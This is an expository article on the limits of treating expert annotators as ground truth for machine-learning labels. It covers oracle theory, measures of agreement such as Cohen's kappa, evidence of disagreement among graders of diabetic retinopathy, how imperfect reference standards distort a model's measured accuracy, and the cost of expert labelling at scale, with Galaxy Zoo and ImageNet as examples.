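# Human experts as the source of truth for training data: limits of scale and annotator bias

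## Labels, annotators and oracles

Supervised learning is machine learning from examples that come with answers. A program for detecting eye disease, for instance, learns from retinal photographs, each with a note that the disease is present or absent. The note is called a label, and the person who wrote it is an annotator. When labelling requires specialist knowledge, as with medical scans or astronomical images, the annotators are often experts, and developers usually treat their labels as the truth. This assumes that each item has a right label, that an expert can identify it, that the mistakes experts still make have no pattern, and that experts can label enough items. It also assumes that the program will learn the task rather than the annotators' individual habits.

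These assumptions matter because of how training works. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, that turns an item (here a photograph) into an output (here "disease" or "no disease"). Training runs through the labelled items, compares each output with the label, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the mismatch. Write xᵢ for item number i, ỹᵢ for its label, f for the model and ℓ for a measure of mismatch. Training then looks for the parameters that minimise

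(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), ỹᵢ),

the average mismatch over n items. The actual condition of the eye, yᵢ, does not occur in the formula. It affects training only through whatever the annotator wrote down.

Testing a model also depends on the annotators. To find out whether a model has learned anything beyond its training items, developers set aside some labelled items, run the trained model on them, and count how often its output matches the label. The same people often labelled both sets. Suppose the test set holds 1,000 photographs and the annotator mislabelled 50 of them. A model that classified every eye correctly would score 95%, so developers would prefer a model that reproduced all the annotator's labels, including the mistakes, and scored 100%.

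### The oracle

Computer scientists often call the source of labels an oracle. The word entered the theory of computation with Turing (1938), in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. Turing imagined a machine that follows a fixed table of instructions except in one special state, where it refers a mathematical question to an "oracle" and continues along one of two paths depending on the answer. He declined to describe the oracle further, except to say that it "cannot be a machine". Supposing that it existed made it possible to identify problems that even a machine with such help could not solve. How the oracle got its answers did not matter, because Turing stipulated that they were correct.

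The word "oracle" kept this stipulation when it moved into learning theory. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, gave a learning program two sources of information about an unknown concept. One supplies randomly drawn examples of the concept. The other, a routine named ORACLE, takes any item the program submits and returns 1 if the item falls under the concept and 0 if it does not. ORACLE cannot make an error, because its output is by definition the concept's value for that item. Valiant also remarked that in a real system the oracle might be a human expert, a database of past observations, or a deduction system. A human oracle is thus a person in a role whose definition rules out mistakes.

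Early work recognised that human experts fit the role of oracle imperfectly. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, compared several kinds of question that a program might put to an oracle. In a membership query, the program asks whether a particular item belongs to the concept. In an equivalence query, it submits a complete description of the concept and asks whether the description is exactly right; if not, the oracle must produce a counterexample. Angluin thought it reasonable to ask a domain expert to classify cases, but perhaps unreasonable to expect correct answers to equivalence queries. Even classification could be difficult when the program makes up its own cases. With X-rays of possible tumours, for example, the program might struggle to generate a simulated image that shows the features it wants to ask about.

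*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes a 1992 experiment in which Baum and Lang had people label images of handwritten characters generated by a learning program. Many of the images were hybrids with no recognisable symbol in them, so the people had no correct answer to give. In the formal theory, the oracle always has a correct answer because every item either falls under the concept or does not. Settles nonetheless gives a human annotator as an example of an oracle, and that is now the ordinary usage in active learning, in which the program chooses which items people should label.

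Software engineers borrowed the word "oracle" separately, and they have been more candid about the flaws of human oracles. A test oracle is a procedure that decides whether a program's behaviour is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. Sometimes a formal specification can serve as the oracle. Where nothing like that exists, a human tester has to judge the output, and much of the research that Barr and colleagues review tries to reduce this work. *A Survey on Test Oracles* describes human oracles as "error-prone, slow, and very expensive". In one line of work that Barr and colleagues cite, testers judged outputs faster and more accurately when the test inputs were readable text instead of arbitrary characters.

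In the same survey, Barr and colleagues define the ground truth as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and say that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. They measure real oracles against it. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. They also note that human oracles can be both if one takes the philosophical view that correctness is a matter of human assessment. That view is coherent, and may be the natural one for some tasks, such as judging whether a joke is funny. It is much harder to hold for a retinal photograph, because the patient either has the disease or does not, regardless of the label.

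Donmez and Carbonell (2008), in *Proactive learning*, set out what the textbook oracle takes for granted. They identified four idealisations:

- It is infallible: its answers are never wrong.
- It is indefatigable: it always answers, however many questions it gets and however hard they are.
- It is individual: there is only one of it, so the question of whom to ask, or whom to believe, never comes up.
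- It is insensitive to cost: its answers are free, or all have the same price.

Human experts make mistakes, tire or decline to answer, differ from one another, and take longer on hard cases than on easy ones. Donmez and Carbonell proposed dropping all four assumptions that experts behave otherwise. Their method chooses which item to label and which oracle to ask in a single calculation that weighs the expected benefit against a fixed budget. On several data sets, it did better in most cases than relying on a single imperfect oracle.

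Of the four failures, a wrong label is the hardest to notice because it looks the same as a right one. A developer can see a missing answer or a large invoice, and can find disagreements between two annotators by comparing their files. Finding a wrong label requires an independent way to check the answer, and the developer turned to an expert because there was no such way or it was too expensive.

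### Ground truth and gold standard

"Ground truth" was at first an almost literal term. In remote sensing, the study of the earth's surface from aircraft and satellites, it meant what people found when they went and looked. Hoffer (1971), in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, describes it as measurements and observations of the surface materials that the instruments sense from afar, such as the crop in a field, its height and its condition. In an early link with machine learning, Joyce (1978), in *Procedures for Gathering Ground Truth Information for a Supervised Approach*, set out for NASA how to collect such data for computers that classified land cover from satellite scans.

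By the time of Hoffer's talk, the term "ground truth" had already fallen into some disfavour. Errors in data collection had sometimes made the "truth" false, and there were so many variables that one could wonder what the truth of a situation was. Some of the data also came from large-scale aerial photographs rather than from the ground. Hoffer preferred the term "surface observations". His talk also shows that an accurate measurement could easily become a wrong label if it was taken at a different time from the image. For crop moisture or temperature, a delay of a day or two between the flight and the fieldwork could cause serious errors of interpretation, and in studies of water temperature a gap of two hours was critical.

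This kind of ground truth had faults, but unlike many later labels, it came from somewhere other than the image. *Ground Truth Sampling and LANDSAT Accuracy Assessment* treats the way one determines ground truth independently of the remote sensing data as the key factor in any accuracy assessment. Hoffer's team could ask a farmer which variety of seed was in a field and when the farmer had planted it, which nobody could have observed directly. Developers of machine-learning systems still call their labels ground truth, but an annotator who labels a photograph often has only the photograph, which is also all that the model has.

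Machine learning took the term "gold standard" from medical testing, which had taken it from money, where it meant a currency with a fixed value in gold. In medicine, it means the best available test for a condition, which researchers use to evaluate cheaper or less invasive tests. For many cancers this is a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample under a microscope. The best available test can still be wrong, and a biopsy result depends on the pathologist's judgment. "Reference standard" is a more neutral term for the labels that a given study treats as correct. Ground truth, in the strict sense, is the actual state of affairs that those labels are meant to record. Every study has a reference standard, but how closely it matches the ground truth is an empirical question that often can't be answered within the study.

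### Measuring errors and agreement

Labels can differ from the ground truth because of random or systematic error. The direction of a random error does not depend on the item or the annotator. For example, if a kitchen scale's reading flickers a few grams above and below the true weight, averaging many weighings mostly cancels the error. A systematic error, or bias, recurs in the same direction on the same kind of item. If the scale's zero is 50 grams too high, averaging does not remove the error. A perceptual bias is a systematic error that comes from how an item looks or is presented, not from ignorance of the labelling rules.

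To describe an annotator's errors, researchers use a confusion matrix, a table that gives, for each true class, how often the annotator assigns each label. Suppose that 100 people have had a definitive examination, which found disease in 30 of them, and that an annotator then labels their photographs without knowing the results:

| | Labelled "disease" | Labelled "no disease" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
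| Disease present | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Disease absent | 7 | 63 | 70 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases the annotator labels diseased, here 24/30 or 0.80. Specificity is the share of healthy cases the annotator labels healthy, here 63/70 or 0.90. (In software testing terms, if accepting an output as correct counts as a "positive", a complete oracle has a sensitivity of 1 and a sound oracle has a specificity of 1.) Overall accuracy can hide a low value of either measure. If only one person in 100 had the disease, an annotator who always wrote "no disease" would be right in 99% of cases, with a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. With more than two classes, the matrix also shows which classes the annotator confuses, for instance whether they tend to label severe cases as moderate.

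All of this requires the true classes, which most projects do not have. What they can usually get is a second annotator. Suppose that two annotators, A and B, independently label 100 photographs:

| | B: "disease" | B: "no disease" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "disease" | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: "no disease" | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They give the same label to 80 photographs, so their raw agreement is 0.80. Some of that would occur even if neither of them looked at the pictures. Each uses the label "disease" 30% of the time. If they handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would both write "disease" on 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of the photographs and both write "no disease" on 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, which makes a chance agreement of 0.58. Cohen's kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen devised, corrects for this. With pₒ for the observed agreement and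 pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. The annotators achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would give. The correction for chance can be large. If A and B had each labelled ten photographs "disease", but never the same ones, and had agreed on "no disease" for the other 80, raw agreement would again be 0.80. Chance agreement would be 0.82, and kappa would fall slightly below zero, which is appropriate because they never agreed on a case of disease.

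The table for A and B looks much like a confusion matrix and is easy to read as one. If a study uses A as the reference standard, B has a sensitivity of 20/30, or 0.67, and a specificity of 60/70, or 0.86. These numbers measure how closely B agrees with A, which is the same as B's accuracy only if A is right.

A high kappa does not show that A is right. Suppose that 20 of the 100 photographs show real disease, and that ten others show a smudge from the camera lens that both annotators, who trained in the same clinic, mistake for a lesion. Both label the same 30 photographs "disease", so kappa is 1. Yet each has wrongly labelled ten of the 80 healthy eyes, for a specificity of 0.875, and comparing their labels would not reveal these errors. Adding a third annotator from the same clinic would make the labels look more reliable without exposing the errors.

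Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If each photograph has one right label out of two, exactly one annotator is wrong whenever A and B differ. The 20 disagreements in the table therefore include 20 errors, so the two annotators' average error rate is at least 10%. It could be much higher, because both could be wrong on any of the 80 photographs where they agree.

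## Why an expert's label is treated as the truth

The assumptions behind expert labelling amount to an argument with five premises:

1. Each item has a correct label.
2. A trained expert can perceive it.
3. The errors that experts still make are few and unsystematic.
4. Developers can obtain enough such labels.
5. A model trained on the labels learns the task and not the labeller.

If all five hold, a model trained on expert labels should give mostly right answers, and the share of test labels it matches should be close to its real accuracy.

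Training and testing depend on these premises to different degrees. Training requires a great many labels, but a model can still learn from them if some contain random errors. Testing requires far fewer labels, but they need to be more accurate, because even a random error can cause a model's correct answer to be marked wrong. Labels that are good enough for training can therefore be too inaccurate for testing.

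### Expert labelling in practice

Some recent papers state outright that expert labelling is the best method available. In *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment*, Weitl-Harms and Hastings (2026) tested whether large language models could tell from short comments how 106 people felt about two pieces of software. For the right answers, they used the average scores of three annotators: themselves and a research student. They justified this by writing that in-house manual annotation is "generally considered the gold standard by data scientists". Weitl-Harms, Hastings and Lum (2024) had made the same claim in *Using LLMs to Establish Implicit User Sentiment of Software Desirability*.

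Both papers cite V7's *What is Data Labeling and How to Do It Efficiently* (2021), a tutorial from a company that sells labelling software and services. The tutorial rates the quality of in-house labelling as the highest possible and describes the work as "generally done by data scientists and data engineers", but it does not mention a gold standard. Both papers misreport this remark about who usually does the labelling as those people's opinion of it.

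The labelling was careful. The three annotators worked independently, and for one of the two products their scores for whole responses correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Weitl-Harms and Hastings said they had included the student partly because researchers who label their own test data may bias it. But the study had no scores from the respondents themselves, so the correlations show only that three software developers read the comments in much the same way.

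Medical researchers rely on experts just as heavily. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, from 2025, examined 167 datasets used to measure the accuracy of eye-imaging systems. The reference standard was typically an experienced person's reading of the same image the system received. One grader had labelled 29 of the datasets, two had labelled 43, and three or more had labelled 41. The publications did not give a number for the other 54. Some researchers still use a single reader. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, from October 2026, describes a test of an eye-screening system against one ophthalmologist with more than fifteen years of experience. In dentistry, *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, also from October 2026, reviewed 44 studies of software for detecting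 infection at the root of a tooth and found that 33 had compared the software with an expert's reading of the same image. According to the review, a figure obtained this way "describes agreement with a reader".

### Three defences of the practice

Sometimes an expert's opinion is the most direct evidence available. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent eleven months in the radiology department of a large American hospital, observing how 23 managers, all medically trained, assessed five AI tools. One tool estimated the age of a child's skeleton from an X-ray of the hand. Doctors make this estimate by finding the closest match in an atlas of images, but different doctors use different atlases, and no further test can settle who is right. "There's no gold standard," one radiologist told the researchers. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters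 for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) makes a similar case for a panel of physicians who marked written answers, calling the panel a "practical reference standard" for an inherently interpretive task.

This is a good reason to use experts, but it does not make their labels more accurate. It also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. For breast cancer, developers can check a radiologist's opinion against a biopsy or several years of follow-up, and those who use the opinion alone are usually saving money or time.

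Another defence is that expert practice defines the category. Eye doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to blood vessels in the retina, on a five-step scale from none through mild, moderate and severe to proliferative. Clinicians drew up the scale, and if qualified readers who apply it all call a photograph "moderate", it is hard to see what further fact could make them wrong. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes a case that seems to support this view. Three retina specialists found that the written definitions did not clearly classify some photographs with many haemorrhages as either moderate or severe. After they agreed on more precise definitions, many of their disagreements disappeared.

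That defence works for the boundaries between grades, but not for the lesions the grades depend on. A microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in the wall of a retinal blood vessel, is either present or absent regardless of how anyone labels it.

The defence that expert practice defines the right answer also depends on experts agreeing with one another, because otherwise a question can have more than one right answer. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians judged whether choices in 50 clinical cases promoted a given value, violated it or were neutral towards it. All eight had helped to write or approve the cases, yet pairs of them gave the same answer only 59.0% of the time on average. In 83% of the disagreements, one physician had answered "neutral" and the other had not, so they mostly disagreed about whether the value was at stake at all.

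The last argument for treating an expert's label as the truth is consistency. hamel.dev's *Should I outsource annotation & labeling to a third party?*, a guide for companies that build products on language models, advises most teams to appoint a "Benevolent Dictator", one in-house expert with the final say on quality. The expert sets a single standard and knows things about users that no written rubric captures, while outside annotators can create more disagreements than they resolve. This advice is sensible when the company decides what a good product is, because the expert's judgment then comes close to defining success. It is weaker for diagnosing a disease, because relying on one doctor removes disagreement between doctors but leaves that doctor's errors in place, without a second set of labels that might have revealed them.

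### Ranking the reference standards

Not all expert-based standards are equally trustworthy. From best to worst, the usual options are:

- a later outcome or a tissue test;
- an adjudicated panel, meaning experts who label separately and then settle their disagreements by discussion;
- a majority vote of experts who label separately and do not confer;
- a single expert.

The ranking reflects how well each method can correct a reader's first impression. When a single expert labels an image, nobody checks the label. In a majority vote, two readers can overrule a third's mistake, but they can also outvote a reader who alone has noticed a small lesion. On an adjudicated panel, that reader can point out the lesion and persuade the others. A biopsy or a later outcome adds evidence from outside the image, which can show that every reader was wrong.

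*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) compared the lower three options on 1,100 chest X-rays. Six radiologists looked for six kinds of finding, first alone and then in two panels of three that discussed disagreements online. Using two panels let the researchers check whether separate groups reached the same labels. Majority votes agreed better than individual readers did for all six findings, and discussion improved agreement further for some. These results measure how reproducible the labels are, so they support the ranking only indirectly, because two panels can make the same mistakes.

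For eye disease, *Reference Standard for Validation of Age-Related Macular Degeneration Screening Algorithms*, from April 2026, describes a four-level scheme that Abràmoff and colleagues proposed. The top level is for standards that have a known link to patients' later vision and are applied by an independent reading centre, where trained graders assess images for clinical studies. The second level is for reading-centre protocols that are reproducible but have no such link.

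Even the top level still involves expert judgment. In *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024), the top-level standard was a majority vote of three graders. It ranked that high because the graders had wide-field photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina, and because they used scales whose grades are known to predict vision loss. Tissue tests also involve expert judgment. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall and only 48% on borderline cases with abnormal cells.

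A later outcome may also measure something other than what the label was meant to record. Two of the dental studies labelled pre-treatment X-rays by how the treatment had turned out three or nine years later. The dental review points out that this tests whether software can predict recovery, not whether it can detect a current infection. Hoffer's fieldworkers had a similar problem when they measured a crop days after the aircraft had passed. Some outcomes are never known. Lebovitz and colleagues note that a patient who does not return may have had the right diagnosis, may have recovered despite a wrong one, or may have got worse and gone elsewhere. The ranking holds best when the higher standard measures the same condition at the same time.

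The hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues observed tried five tools whose labels came from several levels of the ranking. The developers of the bone-age tool had averaged the estimates of three paediatric radiologists, and four radiologists had labelled the X-rays for a tool that sorted chest cases by urgency. For a tool that outlined brain tumours, one of four experts had drawn each outline and a neuroradiologist had approved it. The two breast-cancer tools had stronger labels. One used biopsy results, and the other used biopsy results or a doctor's diagnosis after a year of follow-up. All five tools had impressive published accuracy, but they disappointed the managers when the hospital tried them, and one brain-tumour outline included half the scalp.

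Poor expert labels may have misled the developers, but the hospital's trials cannot show whether they did, because the managers judged the tools mainly against labels from one or two of their own radiologists. A low score could mean that the tool was wrong, that the radiologist was wrong, or that the hospital's images and conventions differed from the developers'. For the breast-cancer tools, the hospital's reference standard was in most cases one radiologist's opinion, which ranks below the labels the developers had used. A manager who reviewed the mammogram results concluded that both the model and the radiologist had often been wrong.

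When the managers asked how the developers had obtained expert opinions, they learned that radiologists for the mammogram tool had read each image without seeing the patient's earlier ones, so that they would have the same information as the software. In ordinary practice, radiologists consider it malpractice not to look at earlier images. The breast-ultrasound tool used two cropped images and none of the clinical details that doctors at the hospital thought essential. Experts earn their reputations through work done with earlier images and clinical details, so those reputations may not be a good guide to the accuracy of labels they assign from a single image.

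The hospital continued with three of the five tools, including the one that had drawn the scalp. Its managers had concluded that their own method of measuring brain tumours was so poor that almost anything would improve on it.

### How well specialists see diabetic eye disease

Krause and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, directly tested whether experts can perceive the right label. They used 1,958 retinal photographs from American screening clinics, of which 1,813 were clear enough to grade fully. Three retina specialists graded each photograph on their own. The specialists then reviewed every photograph they had graded differently, partly in person, until they reached a consensus. Three ophthalmologists who were not retina specialists also graded the photographs. The researchers then compared everyone's original grades with the consensus.

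The table shows how well each reader detected retinopathy that was moderate or worse, the level at which a patient should see a specialist.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialist A | 74.6% | 99.1% |
| Retina specialist B | 74.4% | 99.3% |
| Retina specialist C | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| Majority of the retina specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Ophthalmologist A | 75.2% | 99.1% |
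| Ophthalmologist B | 74.9% | 97.9% |
| Ophthalmologist C | 76.4% | 97.5% |
| Majority of the ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |

The specialists almost never raised a false alarm, but each of them missed between a sixth and a quarter of the cases that they later agreed were there. Their majority vote missed fewer, but still missed 25 of the 210 photographs that showed moderate or worse disease by the final consensus. It had graded 22 of those 25 as having no retinopathy at all, so most of the misses were not disagreements about the boundary between mild and moderate disease.

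Discussion changed 113 of the majority grades, and 97 of those changes made the grade more severe. If the specialists' errors had been random, the split should have been closer to even, although the large number of healthy eyes in the sample leaves room for errors in both directions. A lesion that is hard for one specialist to see tends to be hard for the others too, so a majority vote cannot correct for missing it.

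A retina specialist went through 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the consensus, and recorded a likely reason for each. The commonest were:

| Likely reason | Photographs | Ophthalmologists' grade too mild | Ophthalmologists' grade too severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm | 69 | 63 | 6 |
| Artefact confused with a lesion | 39 | 6 | 33 |
| Haemorrhage confused with a microaneurysm | 30 | 16 | 14 |
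| Extent of the lesions | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Disagreement over whether a haemorrhage was present | 19 | 15 | 4 |

Across all 193 photographs, the ophthalmologists' grade was too mild in 114 and too severe in 79. These totals are fairly balanced because they combine errors with opposite tendencies. When ophthalmologists overlooked a microaneurysm, they nearly always graded the eye too mild. When there was an artefact, such as a mark left by dust on the lens, they usually graded it too severe. Krause and colleagues observed that the same lens or dust spot kept producing artefacts, which caused the same disagreement across many photographs. Only confusion between haemorrhages and microaneurysms led to errors with no clear direction.

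These figures may overstate the specialists' accuracy in one respect and understate it in another. The consensus came from the same three specialists whose accuracy it was used to measure, and they discussed only the photographs on which they had disagreed. If all three overlooked the same lesion, the study counted them as right, so their true sensitivity may have been lower. They also sharpened their definitions during the discussions, and said afterwards that they had worked more precisely than doctors do in everyday practice. Some of their original grades may therefore have been reasonable under the looser definitions they started with.

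Experts also disagree with themselves. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), which is mainly about modelling each doctor separately, reports that two experts who graded the same retinal photograph agreed 55.4% of the time. An expert who saw the same photograph again later repeated the original grade 70.7% of the time. This supports the claim that one expert is more consistent than several, but that expert still changed the grade on almost three photographs in ten.

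If each photograph has exactly one right grade, disagreement between experts on 44.6% of photographs implies an average error rate of at least 22%, and experts' inconsistency when regrading the same photographs implies at least 15%. These rates are for the full five-step scale and count mistaking mild disease for moderate the same as mistaking no disease for proliferative disease. Doctors do better when they only have to decide whether to refer the patient.

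### Recent evidence on expert agreement

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found similar results. In *Examining the Visual Search Behaviour of Experts* (2025), 15 optometrists and 8 ophthalmologists graded retinal photographs from an existing dataset. Their answers matched the dataset's grade 64.8% of the time, and 86.3% of the time when the only question was whether to refer the patient. Agreement was lowest for moderate retinopathy, at 37.5%.

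Raw agreement can look much better when most eyes are healthy. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, from June 2026, two graders agreed on 92.8% of cases, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.52. Those two figures imply that the graders would have agreed on about 85% of cases by chance.

How well experts agree also depends on the disease. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026), three retina specialists labelled 6,904 photographs from a Korean hospital. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.971 for blocked retinal veins and 0.896 for diabetic retinopathy, but 0.658 for age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. The share of photographs labelled as showing macular degeneration ranged from 7.8% to 17.4% across the three specialists.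 Random slips would not produce a gap that wide on thousands of shared images, so at least one specialist was applying a consistently stricter or looser standard than the others.

The majority vote of these three specialists had a sensitivity of 97.4% for diabetic retinopathy and 84.5% for macular degeneration, measured against the adjudicated labels. Both figures are probably too high, because Baek and colleagues excluded photographs when a senior ophthalmologist could not decide whether they showed the disease. This removed 47 photographs for retinopathy and 131 for macular degeneration. They had little choice, since an accuracy calculation needs a definite label for each item, but the excluded photographs were among those on which experts do worst.

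*Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system*, from July 2026, also found few false alarms and many misses. It compared clinicians' routine decisions about whether a patient's macular degeneration was active with the decisions of senior graders, who had the full medical record and settled their differences by adjudication. The clinicians' specificity was 98.3% and their sensitivity 86.2%.

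Experts can come to agree more closely with practice. In *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity*, from 2025, two doctors training in retinal disease met weekly with a senior specialist to discuss their differences. After eight meetings, their agreement on the severity of retinopathy had reached a kappa of 0.91. Their agreement on how much of the retina had lost its blood supply was moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Meetings like these teach people to apply the same convention, which may or may not be the right one, and the trainees would also have learned the senior specialist's own habits.

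Outside eye care, *SAGE* (2026) reports agreement among three medical experts on 100 images from inside the digestive tract. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for more than two annotators, was 0.531 for which section of the tract an image showed and 0.512 for which anatomical landmark was visible. Both questions have a definite right answer, since the camera was in one place, but the experts had trouble working it out from a still image.

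The largest of these studies used text from HealthBench, a set of health conversations for testing language models. Physicians judged whether a model's reply met specific criteria, and Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. In 22.5% of cases, the physicians who judged the same reply on the same criterion disagreed. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and split over the ones in between.

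Borgohain and Mariathas then asked where the variation in the judgments came from. Differences in physicians' overall leniency accounted for 2.4% of it, and differences between the criteria for 15.8%. Neither accounted for the remaining 81.8%. The low figure for physicians doesn't establish the premise that experts' errors are unsystematic, because it measures only a general tendency to say yes or no. A physician who is strict about emergencies and lax about medication could have average leniency overall, and that habit would fall in the 81.8%.

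They also found that missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Developers could reduce disagreement by giving annotators more information, but the effect would be small because these two problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### Testing a model against imperfect labels

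Suppose that 1,000 patients take part in a test of a new model and that 100 of them are ill. The reference standard is an expert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, roughly what the retina specialists achieved on their own. The expert labels 80 of the ill patients "ill" and misses 20. Of the 900 healthy patients, the expert labels 9 "ill" by mistake. Now suppose that the model is perfect:

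| | Expert: "ill" | Expert: "healthy" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: "ill" (all really ill) | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Model: "healthy" (all really healthy) | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 89 | 911 | 1,000 |

The developers do not know who is really ill, so they take the expert's labels as correct. Of the 89 patients the expert labelled "ill", the model also labelled 80 "ill", for an apparent sensitivity of 80/89, or about 90%. Of the 911 the expert labelled "healthy", the model also labelled 891 "healthy", for an apparent specificity of 891/911, or about 98%. The model made no mistakes, but it appears to have missed 9 ill patients and raised 20 false alarms because the expert mislabelled those 29 patients.

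The size of the effect depends on how common the disease is. If p is the share of patients who are ill, s the expert's sensitivity and c the expert's specificity, then a perfect model has

apparent sensitivity = ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)),

apparent specificity = (1 − p)c / ((1 − p)c + p(1 − s)).

With p = 0.10, these give the figures above. If only one patient in 100 is ill, the apparent sensitivity drops to about 45%, even though neither the expert nor the model has changed. There are then so many healthy patients that the expert's rare false alarms outnumber the real cases the expert finds, and each false alarm the model correctly rejects is scored as a missed case.

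Other models' scores in the original test would also have little to do with their quality. A model that copied the expert exactly would score 100% on both measures while missing a fifth of the ill patients. A second expert, just as good as the first but with unrelated errors, would agree on about 64 of the 89 patients labelled "ill", for an apparent sensitivity of 72%. The test would rank the copy first, the perfect model second and the second expert last. Developers who knew the first expert's true sensitivity and specificity could correct for some of this, but measuring those would require a better reference standard, which they could use for the test instead.

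Krause and colleagues saw a similar distortion when they scored the same models against two standards, the specialists' majority vote and an adjudicated consensus. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen diseased eye than to a randomly chosen healthy one. When they gave the model more detailed photographs for detecting mild or worse retinopathy, the AUC seemed to hardly change against the majority vote but rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus. A likely explanation is that the extra detail made microaneurysms visible to the model, since one could occupy a single pixel or less in the low-resolution photographs. The majority vote had missed many of the mild cases, so a model that learned to find them got no credit for it.

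A weak standard can also make a model look better than it is. For moderate or worse disease, an earlier Google model had an AUC of 0.952 against the majority vote and 0.942 against the consensus. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) describes a more serious case, in which expert raters of classroom teaching had very low reliability. On standard measures, some models appeared to rate the same lessons better than humans did. Using methods that allow for unreliable labels, Hardy found that models were relying on spurious correlations and that both the models and the human raters had racial biases.

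## How many labels experts can supply

The fourth premise is that developers can obtain enough expert labels. Whether they can depends on simple arithmetic:

hours = items × labels per item × seconds per label / 3,600.

Suppose a developer has a million photographs and wants three experts to label each one, at 30 seconds a label. The work comes to 1,000,000 × 3 × 30 / 3,600 = 25,000 hours. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 12.5 years. At $100 an hour, the labels would cost $2.5 million.

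Photographs are quick to label. An expert may need hours to judge a long report or a computer program, and the total grows in proportion:

| Item | Time per label | Hours for a million items, three labels each | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture that needs only a glance | 0.5 seconds | 417 | $42,000 |
| Picture that needs a careful look | 30 seconds | 25,000 | $2.5 million |
| Long report or program | 3 hours | 9,000,000 | $900 million |

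For reports and programs, the time per label matters far more than the number of labels per item. Collecting one label per item instead of three would still take 3 million hours, and the developer would lose the disagreements that reveal errors. In practice the developer has to label fewer items. The $2.5 million that buys labels for a million photographs would cover about 2,800 reports, and the true number would be lower because the formula leaves out the time experts spend learning the labelling rules and settling their disagreements.

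### Galaxies, everyday objects and eyes

Astronomers faced this problem in the 2000s. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey had photographed nearly a million galaxies, and researchers wanted to know which were spirals and which were smooth, rounded ellipticals. Kevin Schawinski, an astronomer at Oxford, sorted about 50,000 by eye. In July 2007 he and his colleagues launched Galaxy Zoo, a website where anyone could classify galaxies by clicking one of six buttons.

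By 28 November that year, 85,276 Galaxy Zoo volunteers had cast more than 36 million votes on 893,212 galaxies (Land, Slosar and colleagues, 2008). That was about 39 votes per galaxy after the researchers removed repeat votes by the same person. To produce as many labels alone, Schawinski would have had to sort about 700 more batches of 50,000 galaxies. If a vote took five seconds, the volunteers put in 50,000 hours in total, or 25 working years, but only about 35 minutes each on average.

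The volunteers' classifications agreed very well with those of professional astronomers. But only about a third of the objects (291,626) had a category that won more than 80% of the votes. Land and colleagues argued that more votes would change this set by no more than random noise. For the other two thirds, more votes would have shown more precisely how much the volunteers disagreed, but would not have resolved the disagreement.

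ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs of everyday things, began with a similar calculation. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017) describes their original plan for 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate images in each. Three people would check every image, at two images a second. That makes 600 million seconds, which they gave as about 19 years, but this assumes that somebody is working day and night. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 83 years.

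The ImageNet team first relied on undergraduates. They then considered having algorithms do part of the work, but judged that a dataset made by machines could be no better than the best algorithms of the time. Finally, they used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where 49,000 people from 167 countries worked on the images between 2007 and 2010. The finished dataset has over 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

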